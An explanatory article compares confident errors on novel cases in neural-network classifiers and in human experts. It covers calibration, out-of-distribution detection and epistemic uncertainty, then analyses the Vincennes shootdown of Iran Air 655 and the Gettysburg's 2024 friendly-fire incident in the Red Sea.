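# Confident misjudgment of novel situations in human experts and neural networks

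## What novelty, confidence and calibration mean

People and machine-learning models both learn from past cases, and both can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a new case differs from those. Psychologists were studying errors of this kind by the 1940s, and machine-learning researchers began studying a closely related problem in earnest around 2016. The errors matter most when someone acts on the answer. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter and shot it down.

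In a simple human example, *On the Perception of Incongruity* (Bruner and Postman, 1949) describes an experiment in which 28 students saw playing cards for fractions of a second, including some painted the wrong color for their suit. Shown a red six of spades, a student might report "with considerable assurance" an ordinary six of spades or six of hearts. All but one of the students made such substitutions. On average, they needed 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick card. The explanation for these errors is less settled than the errors themselves. FORRT's entry on the study, in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat, from 2011, whose outcome was mixed and whose findings do not fit the idea that people resist incongruity.

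The machine example comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, on computer-generated pictures of ordinary vehicles. The classifier labeled a fire truck in its usual pose "fire truck" with probability 0.99, but labeled a fire truck in an odd pose "fireboat" with probability 0.98.

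In what follows a *judge* is whoever or whatever gives the answer, a person or a model.

### Three kinds of novelty

A *novel situation* is a case unlike those the judge learned from. For a model, such a case is usually called an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different distribution (roughly, a different source or mix of cases) than the training data. An input from the same distribution is *in-distribution*. A case can be novel in at least three ways, which affect the judge quite differently.

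**Familiar things under new conditions.** You can know a friend's voice well and still fail to recognize it on a bad phone line. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this, *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. The fire truck is an example. In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 got 83% of the rendered objects right from ordinary angles, but its accuracy on the median object was about 3% when they rotated and moved the objects at random. The difficulty of a picture can also depend on who or what is judging it, and on how long they have. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that most networks were still brittle, but Google's Gemini 1.5 was very robust.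 People also did well, but they fell to the networks' level when the experimenters limited their viewing time.

In a **semantic shift**, the judge meets something for which it has no category. For example, a small child who knows dogs and cats but has never heard of foxes sees a fox and calls it a dog. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs and then shown an airplane. Both of its possible answers are wrong, but it may give one with high confidence if the airplane happens to share some feature that separates cats from dogs.

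Experts can also lack a category for what they encounter. In late August 1999, a physician in Queens, New York, reported two patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. On September 3, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that the cause was St. Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne virus well known in the United States. The laboratory had tested for antibodies to the common North American viruses of this type, according to CDC's *Outbreak of West Nile-Like Viral Encephalitis* (1999). The actual cause was West Nile virus, a close relative that nobody had isolated in the western hemisphere before. Some antibody tests for one virus also react to the other.

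There were signs that the first diagnosis was wrong. Birds were dying in large numbers, which St. Louis encephalitis was not known to cause, and the state laboratory's genetic tests for that virus kept coming back negative. *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that when city officials asked about the birds on September 10, a CDC ecologist replied that the two outbreaks were probably a coincidence. The correction began on September 23, after CDC retested the samples against a wider set of viruses that included West Nile. Officials put no probability on the first diagnosis, so their confidence has to be judged from how they acted on it. They ordered mosquito spraying, which was luckily the right response to either virus. Unlike the cat-dog classifier, the virologists could expand their list of possible answers, because they knew West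 Nile virus existed and could add it.

Some situations are novel because they **combine familiar parts in a new way**. In a rented car, for example, the wipers may be on the lever that works the indicators in your own car. The red six of spades is another example, since the students had seen plenty of red cards and plenty of spades. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on altered pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the unaltered pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people stayed near 98% on both. About three quarters of the models' errors on altered pictures gave the usual count, such as two ears for a rabbit. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) had found a steeper drop, from 100% to 17%, with five older models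 and a different set of images. These figures measure accuracy, not how sure the models were.

Neither these kinds nor novelty itself has a sharp boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any cutoff for calling the pictures out-of-distribution is a choice somebody makes. The problem is milder for missing categories, because a picture of a frog is plainly outside the range of a cat-dog classifier.

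### Confidence and calibration

*Confidence* is the probability a judge states or implies that its answer is right. A person can state it ("I'm 90% sure") or imply it by how much they are willing to bet. An image classifier produces a raw score for each category it knows, and a final step called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the usual measure of the classifier's confidence. In the cat-dog classifier, the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" add up to 1, so it can't assign any probability to "neither".

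Hendrycks and Gimpel found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that this number corresponds poorly to confidence in any direct sense, but tends to be lower when the classifier is wrong or the input is out-of-distribution. In the vehicle experiment, Inception-v3's typical probability was also lower when it was wrong (0.21) than when it was right (0.41). The fireboat error, at 0.98, was therefore not typical.

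*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Take all the answers a judge gives at 90% confidence. If 90% of them are right, and the same match holds at every other level, the judge is calibrated. In symbols, for every confidence level *s*,

P(answer is right | confidence = *s*) = *s*.

If a judge gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the judge is overconfident by 20 points. With 97 right, the judge would be underconfident by 7. Calibration applies to a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

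Calibration also depends on which cases are included in the average. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 cases, each with 90% confidence, and ten of the cases are novel.

| Cases | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 990 | 901 | 91% | −1 point |
| Novel | 10 | 1 | 10% | +80 points |
| All | 1,000 | 902 | 90.2% | −0.2 points |

On the novel cases the judge is 90% sure and almost always wrong, but there are too few of them to change the total much, so the judge looks very well calibrated in the bottom row. If half of the cases were novel and the judge behaved exactly as before, accuracy would fall to about 50% and overall overconfidence would rise to about 40 points.

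A calibrated classifier can still give individual cases the wrong probability, as is well known in statistics. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. 60% of them do have cancer, so the classifier is calibrated, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The spread of the true probabilities among cases that received the same score is called *grouping loss*, and calibration does not measure it. Both true rates here lie 40 points from the score, so with squared error and subgroups of equal size, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss, and found grouping loss in modern vision and language networks, notably when the data had shifted away from the training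 distribution.

This measure is also an average. For the judge in the table it is about 0.0065, because the ten novel cases carry only a hundredth of the weight. Seeing the 80-point gap requires scoring the novel cases separately, which means knowing which ones they are.

### Two reasons for being unsure

A well-calibrated judge would be less sure of those ten answers. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of doubt, which they usually illustrate with a coin.

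*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the case itself. If you know a coin is fair, you still cannot say how the next toss will land, and watching more tosses will not help. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the judge's own lack of knowledge. If a coin may be bent, you do not know how often it lands heads, but you can estimate this better by tossing it more. In the version of this example in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), a person who has tossed the coin a thousand times knows its bias far better than one who has tossed it a handful of times, though the next toss remains just as random. The error in the estimated bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. For a nearly fair coin, the typical error is about 16 percentage points after ten tosses and 1.6 after a thousand.

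Before the first toss, the sensible forecast for both coins is 50% heads, but for different reasons, so a single probability cannot show which kind of doubt the judge has. The difference may not matter to someone who has to choose right away, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), but it matters a good deal to someone who could first gather more evidence or ask a colleague.

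Novelty adds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the judge's lack of knowledge. A child who sees a fox clearly but has never learned about foxes faces this kind of uncertainty. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is a familiar kind of case, and doubt about it is aleatoric, at least for a judge who has only the smudge to go on. In a confident misjudgment, the judge's stated confidence does not reflect the epistemic uncertainty.

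### The gap, and what a warning would have to detect

*The gap* is the difference between how sure a judge is and how often it is right in novel situations:

gap = average confidence on novel cases − share of novel cases answered correctly.

For the judge in the table, the gap is 90 − 10 = 80 points. The judge can close it by learning to answer such cases better or by becoming less sure of them. If the judge had given those ten answers at 10% confidence, there would be no gap. The judge would know no more than before, but would have warned others not to rely on those answers.

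A third possibility is a warning, which can come from a person's own sense that something is odd or from software that monitors a model. Warnings can fail through a *miss*, where a case needed a warning but got none, or a *false alarm*, where a case got a warning it didn't need. Which cases need one depends on whether warnings are meant to flag unfamiliar cases or cases the judge gets wrong.

The table shows how much detecting novelty differs from detecting errors. A perfect novelty detector would flag all ten novel cases and nothing else. But the judge made 98 errors, 89 of them on familiar cases. Used to detect errors, the same detector would catch 9, miss 89, and raise one false alarm, on the novel case the judge got right. Setting aside the ten flagged cases does remove the gap between confidence and accuracy, since 91% of the remaining 990 answers are right and the judge gave them at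 90% confidence. The 89 remaining errors are expected, because 90% confidence implies about one error in ten.

Guérin and colleagues argue that safety monitors should target errors, and that novelty is only a proxy for them. In their test with brightened photographs, at the brightness level where accuracy was 80%, a monitor that rejected every picture as unfamiliar would discard four right answers for each wrong one it stopped. The argument is strong where models handle new conditions well, but weaker where the model lacks the correct category, because any answer it gives to a novel case is then wrong. A perfect error detector would also be hard to build, since it would almost have to be able to produce the right answers itself.

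Li and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity between answers, which is easy to confuse with both. A cat half hidden behind a sofa may lead the cat-dog classifier to give its two labels equal probability, even though it was trained on thousands of cats. The same classifier may label the airplane "cat" with 99% confidence. A monitor that treats an even split as a sign of novelty would flag the cat and miss the airplane.

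## Scenario fulfillment: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all of the roughly 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had recorded its radar and transponder data on tape, second by second, so investigators could compare what the instruments showed with what the crew told each other. It is usually hard to establish afterwards what information someone had when they misjudged a situation.

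Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) contains his report and comments by General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered.

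### What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake in May 1987, and commanders had since received clearer authority to fire first. In April 1988, during a day of fighting with American ships, Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend.

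On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship opened fire on the boats at 10:13 Iranian time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Under a standing order, operators labeled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The altitudes below come from the ship's system, and the distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Altitude (feet) | Events on the Vincennes |
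|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor has looked for it in the airline schedule |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | He reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Altitude reports to the captain are still correct |
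| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Crew members have begun to report a descent |
| 10:24:05 | – | – | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Crist put the time from first detection to the decision to fire at 7 minutes and 5 seconds. Fogarty's timeline gives 7 minutes and 8 seconds from detection to impact, so one of the two must be slightly off. Fogarty estimated that the captain, William Rogers, learned of a possible threat only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and Rogers spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

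That evening the crew of the Vincennes sent their superiors an account of the engagement. The account differed from the tapes on almost every point that might have distinguished a fighter from an airliner.

| | Recorded | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Above 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well as a Mode III code |
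| Aircraft | Airbus A300 | F-14 |

The most important discrepancy was over whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An airliner that has just taken off climbs, whereas an attacking fighter might well dive toward a ship. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Speed was of little use in telling the two apart, since an Airbus climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400.

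The right-hand column mixes what the crew said before firing with what they remembered afterwards. Flight 655 passed through 7,800 feet twice, first as it climbed and again as it fell, about 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet came from the fall. Others were sure they had seen the figure earlier, and one testified that he couldn't get it out of his mind. The ship did not tape the internal circuit on which the crew passed altitude reports, so the reports of a descent survive only in testimony.

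### The false military code

A transponder is a radio on an aircraft that answers automatic queries with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Mode II is for military aircraft, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with it. The Navy had learned that Iranian F-14s were using Mode II code 1100. A Mode II reply was therefore strong evidence that an aircraft was military. A Mode III reply did little to show that an aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft used that mode too and sometimes flew along airline routes.

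The Vincennes's combat system queried aircraft automatically and matched each reply to a radar track. For Flight 655 it received only Mode III code 6760. The identification supervisor also had a separate console. When he selected a track, the console set a "read gate", a small area from which it would accept replies, and this gate did not move with the aircraft. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner flew toward the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield.

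Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. Its code would then have appeared on the console as if it came from the selected track. Nobody identified the aircraft, and Crist said only that the explanation was plausible. If it is right, the supervisor attributed a real military code to the wrong aircraft. He saw the code early in the flight, and the main system never registered it.

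The F-14 label spread quickly. At least eight people recalled hearing the supervisor's report, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen that the captain's team shared. The wording of the ship's taped radio warnings on the military distress frequency changed from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 10:19 to "Iranian fighter" at 10:21 and "Iranian F-14" at 10:22. The operator sending warnings on the civilian frequency still called the plane an unidentified aircraft at 10:21.

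Flight 655 did not answer the warnings on either channel. Rogers counted this silence as a sign of hostile intent, but the Navy had briefed ships arriving in the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress channel, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

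At 10:21 an officer who had watched the aircraft slowly climb jumped up and correctly suggested "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air, to Rogers and his air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

### Scenario fulfillment as an explanation

The reports of a descent came mainly from the *tactical information coordinator*, a crew member who passed information about aircraft over the internal circuit. According to Crist, the coordinator was certain that the aircraft was an F-14, used every pause on the circuit to update the captain's team, and was shouting by the end. The display at his station would have shown the altitude rising.

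Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked the Navy's medical corps for help. It sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing heavily on their analysis, he wrote that the coordinator appeared to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". He called this *scenario fulfillment*. Crist quoted the medical opinion that "the mind may reject incongruent data" and produce misperceptions that keep a person's view of events consistent.

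Scenario fulfillment was an expert's explanation of one man's behavior on one morning, and both Fogarty and Crist hedged it. Fogarty also left open whether the coordinator misread his screen or read it correctly and then said something else. By the scenario, Fogarty meant an attack by an F-14, and he did not trace it to a particular drill. Some later accounts instead define scenario fulfillment as acting out a training exercise as though it were real.

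Scenario fulfillment is an extreme form of *expectation bias*, the tendency to perceive or weigh evidence so that it agrees with what one already expects. It differs from several other errors that occurred, or might have occurred, on the same ship:

- **Confirmation bias** usually means seeking out or favoring evidence that supports a belief. Someone can do this while reading every instrument correctly. The air-warfare adviser came closer to this error, because he accepted the reports of a descent without checking the altitude display in front of him. He later testified, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable.
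- **Task fixation** means concentrating so hard on one job that other information doesn't get through. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.
- **Continuing with a plan** after circumstances have changed is a poor description of what Rogers did. He had obtained permission to fire at 20 miles, but held off when the aircraft reached that distance, because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

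The false altitudes may also have a simpler explanation, which Fogarty considered "entirely possible". The coordinator may have called out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. As the aircraft approached, its distance fell from 12 miles to 11 and then 10. Someone who took these numbers for thousands of feet would conclude that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

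This explanation fits the numbers better than a general tendency to see what one expects, which would not account for that particular rate of descent. Expectation may still help explain why the slip wasn't caught, since people who believed that a fighter was attacking had little reason to question a report that it was diving.

Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. One radar operator said he heard that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet, although his console showed no altitude. The shared large screen couldn't show changing altitudes either, so the crew members who agreed may mostly have been repeating one person's error.

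### Whether the errors decided the outcome

All three reviewers thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. They disagreed about whether correct information would have changed his decision.

Crowe thought Rogers would probably have had to treat the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label, because it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". He called the misreading of altitude the most puzzling mistake, but doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. The crew was right about the facts he considered decisive: the ship was already in a battle, the aircraft was flying toward it from a military airfield, and nobody aboard the plane had answered the warnings.

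Crist thought the adviser's last report, of a rapid descent toward the ship, "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's data system, he "might not have engaged". The disagreement affected an administrative censure that Crist had issued, which Crowe recommended disapproving. The version of the U.S. Department of Defense report held by the Pentagon's technical library includes an order from the Secretary of Defense to withdraw the censure.

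Crowe's argument has a weakness because he considered the errors largely one at a time. Each time, he judged that the other evidence justified firing, but some of that evidence was also false. If either the military code or the reported dive would have been enough for Rogers to fire, correcting only one would not have changed his decision, but correcting both might have. In Fogarty's comparison, all the errors are corrected at once. A captain with only the tapes' information would have seen an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor, with no sign of a military code, though it would still have been approaching and silent.

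The timing counts somewhat against Crist. Crowe reported that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The coordinator testified that he reported the descent when the aircraft was 11 miles away, possibly at 10 miles, and again at nine. According to the recorded distances, the aircraft was between 12 and 11 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered correctly, his reports came too late to have much influence, but others recalled hearing of a descent when the aircraft was as far as 20 miles away.

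A second American ship, the frigate Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and saw the same aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Two of its crew identified the aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight, and an observer remembered shouting about commercial air. The two said they told an officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides had not recognized an airliner, but he judged the aircraft no threat because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent.

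The response aboard the Sides shows that the available information allowed a calmer judgment, even from someone who thought the aircraft might be a fighter. But comparing the two ships doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of expectation on the Vincennes, because the aircraft was crossing the Sides's path rather than flying straight at it, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats.

David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, was among the critics who later blamed the shooting on Rogers's aggressiveness. The investigation partly supports this view, since the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. But it also records that Rogers was at first prepared to break off from the boats, and that he let the aircraft come well inside the distance at which he had permission to fire. Aggressiveness could explain why the ship was in a battle when an airliner flew over, but not why crew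 members reported that a climbing aircraft was descending.

### In what sense the situation was novel

Flight 655 itself was a routine scheduled flight, climbing normally about three miles from the center of a 20-mile-wide corridor. American crews in the Gulf knew the service well enough to call it the "Haj" flight. It left late that day, which mattered because the aircraft did not match the departure time in the schedule.

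The Vincennes had never been in combat before that day, and its Aegis system had rarely been used in combat on any ship. The crew knew about airliners and had practiced against small boats and attacking aircraft, but now they had to identify an airliner during a real gunfight. The situation combined familiar parts in a new way, like the red six of spades in Bruner and Postman's experiment. The gunfight also made a southbound aircraft from Bandar Abbas look like reinforcement, when on a quiet morning it might have been just a nuisance to identify.

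The crew had trained for some of this in May, in an exercise in the Philippines where the Vincennes had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic. It relied mainly on Mode IV, an encrypted transponder mode that identifies friendly military aircraft. Airliners don't have Mode IV, so it could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter. The ship had also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it deployed early. Fogarty recommended drills in which some of the incoming drones would fly like airliners close to simulated hostile targets. The Navy later funded years of research on decisions under stress.

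The crew's arrangement was also fairly new. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced man in the post that normally coordinated the ship's air defense. In the final minute or so, the less experienced officer pressed "engage" four times while his console kept displaying "select weapon". Fogarty thought that the officer beside Rogers saw him as weak and took over the leading role. The coordinating post should have provided a second check on the altitude reports, but it no longer did.

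Expecting a fighter may still have been reasonable. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Those figures cover only aircraft that seemed worth challenging, but crews learned from those encounters. The psychologist Gary Klein later argued that the crew's expectation came from sound reasoning based on this kind of experience, not from bias.

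### The Gettysburg

The closest recent parallel with a completed investigation is the Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class. (On December 4, 2026, another American aircraft fired on an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that the military blamed "incorrect targeting" and was still investigating, so the case can't yet support any explanation.)

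In December 2024, the Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at the ships after an American air strike. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on December 22, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18 jets that were returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the ship had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

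The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that "expectation and false belief" contributed to the error. The crew believed that two systems for recognizing friendly aircraft were working properly. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and jets share their positions, and *Identification Friend or Foe* (IFF) queries transponders, much as the Vincennes did. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. People on the Gettysburg also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

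IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found faults including stale data and replies that the system did not match to the right radar information. The sailors on duty didn't know that IFF wasn't working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift took over while the jets were returning and saw them as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly.

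A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approaching object is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that a missile never sends a friendly reply. If IFF works well and misses only one friendly jet in 100, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, which raises its probability to about 91%. If IFF misses half of all friendly jets, a missing reply only doubles the odds, and the probability is about 17%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault can reason correctly from the screen and still overestimate the probability of a missile by more than 70 percentage points.

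The Gettysburg case supports the general claim that expectation can produce a confident error, but it offers much less support for scenario fulfillment in Fogarty's sense. The published accounts don't describe anyone turning a correct reading into a false one. The main false expectation was about the instruments, and it led people to misinterpret the lack of a friendly signal. People may have ignored the "data points" because they rejected evidence that did not fit, as the medical team suggested about the Vincennes, or because nobody put the evidence together. Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors to understand what was happening, but the passages made public are too general to show which explanation is right.

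The situation was unfamiliar in some of the same ways as in 1988. Friendly jets came back during a missile attack, much as the airliner had taken off during a gunfight. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not taken part in planning the strike. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The ship's radar coverage was limited until shortly before the shooting because a helicopter was landing.

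Objections had little effect on either ship. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of "forceful backup", a naval term for pressing a concern until someone acts on it, among the causes. Marine Corps Times reported that after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the Gettysburg's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. On the Vincennes, the officer who suggested that the aircraft was an airliner got a raised hand in response.

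The two investigations judged the captains very differently. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. The 2025 investigators found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, and they called the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything available to him. By that standard, Rogers might have been judged more harshly, since displays all around him showed the correct altitudes.

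A rule to trust the display over the people around it would have helped on the Vincennes in 1988 and done harm on the Gettysburg in 2024. The Vincennes's main data system was right and people misreported what it showed, so Fogarty suggested that a captain who relied on the system alone might have held fire. The Gettysburg's system was faulty, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticized the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. A glance at the altitude display would have been a useful check in 1988, but in 2024 the crew needed to find out whether IFF could recognize a friendly jet at all, which they could not have learned from a blank reply.

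## When expectation is sound inference and when it distorts the evidence

Nobody can interpret a radar contact without some idea of what it is likely to be, so expecting an enemy doesn't show that a crew reasoned badly. Psychologists have disagreed about the Vincennes on this point. According to *The psychology of USS Vincennes incident* (2014), Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan told Congress that the captain and crew had suffered from "expectancy bias", another name for expectation bias. Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, objected that this kind of explanation "explains too much".

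### Klein's objection

*"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007), a blog post, sets out Klein's argument about the shooting from *Sources of Power* (1998). Suppose the Vincennes had held its fire and the aircraft had turned out to be an F-14 that attacked the ship. Most of the aircraft that American ships had been challenging were military, so critics could have said that the crew ignored this record because it expected an airliner. Expectation bias would then explain the failure to fire as easily as it explains the firing, so it does little to explain why the crew fired.

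American ships challenged 150 aircraft between June 2 and July 2, 1988. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners, a ratio of 62.5 to 1. The US Department of Defense's report does not identify the other 23. Seven of the challenges were to F-14s, all after June 17, so the crew's particular worry about F-14s was based on recent events.

Klein's objection works well against anyone who infers bias from the outcome alone. It is weaker against the claim that someone misread the altitude and reported a climbing aircraft as descending, because investigators could check that claim against the tapes without deciding whether the captain should have fired.

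Klein instead attributed that error to the design of the display. The console showed altitude as a number in a small readout off to one side and didn't indicate whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier values and compare them. Rogers told Klein that this might take five to ten seconds. Crowe also wanted the ship's large screen to show "ascending" or "descending". A poor display explains how people could lose track of a climb, but not why they would be sure the aircraft was diving. Expectation could explain the direction of the error, though a single incident can't establish that it did.

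### Working out the odds

How much the misreading mattered depends on what a captain should have concluded from correct data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

The *prior odds* are how much likelier one explanation is than another before the evidence comes in. A *likelihood ratio* is how much likelier a piece of evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of evidence assumes that the pieces are independent once you know which explanation is true.

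The two explanations are an attacking military aircraft and an airliner. For now, we take the prior odds from the challenge record, as Klein does. The likelihood ratios in this table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Assumed ratios | Odds, attacker to airliner | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge record only | – | 62.5 to 1 | 98% |
| Correct data: a climb and a civilian code | 20 and 10 in favor of an airliner | 0.3 to 1 | 24% |
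| False reports: a dive and a military code | 20 and 10 in favor of an attacker | 12,500 to 1 | 99.99% |
| Correct data, but attackers often look like this too | 2 and 2 in favor of an airliner | 16 to 1 | 94% |

If the ratios of 20 and 10 are about right, the false reports gave the captain almost no reason to doubt that the aircraft was attacking. With the correct data, it was probably an airliner, though a captain might still have worried about a 24% chance of attack.

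The last row is closer to Crowe's view. He argued that an attacker could use a civilian code or none at all, noting that Iranian F-4s threatening American ships on April 18 had sent no transponder replies all day. He also thought an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an airline corridor if that confused its target. An attacker didn't have to dive either, because Iran had more than 1,000 Maverick missiles, which an aircraft could launch from up to 13 nautical miles away, and American intelligence had reported efforts to fit such weapons to more of its aircraft. On these assumptions, false reports of a dive and a military code would raise the probability only from 94% to 99.6%, which is presumably too small a difference to change a captain's decision to fire.

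Much of the disagreement over the crew's errors is about how Iranian attackers behaved, which psychology can't settle. Crowe's low ratio seems reasonable for the transponder code but is harder to defend for altitude, given how much weight Fogarty put on altitude.

Making the ratios too small is also dangerous. In its standing guidance for the Gulf, the Navy warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be operating in a "normal" manner until the last moment. That may well have been true, but the more closely attackers are expected to resemble ordinary traffic, the less an aircraft's ordinary behavior can count as evidence that it is harmless. At a ratio of 1, ordinary behavior provides no evidence, and the judgment depends only on the prior.

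### Where the prior comes from

The prior is also questionable because the 150 challenged aircraft are a selected sample. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic control center in the week ending July 13, and very few of them could have prompted a warning from a warship. Aircraft that have just left Bandar Abbas are a different group from those a ship has already decided to challenge.

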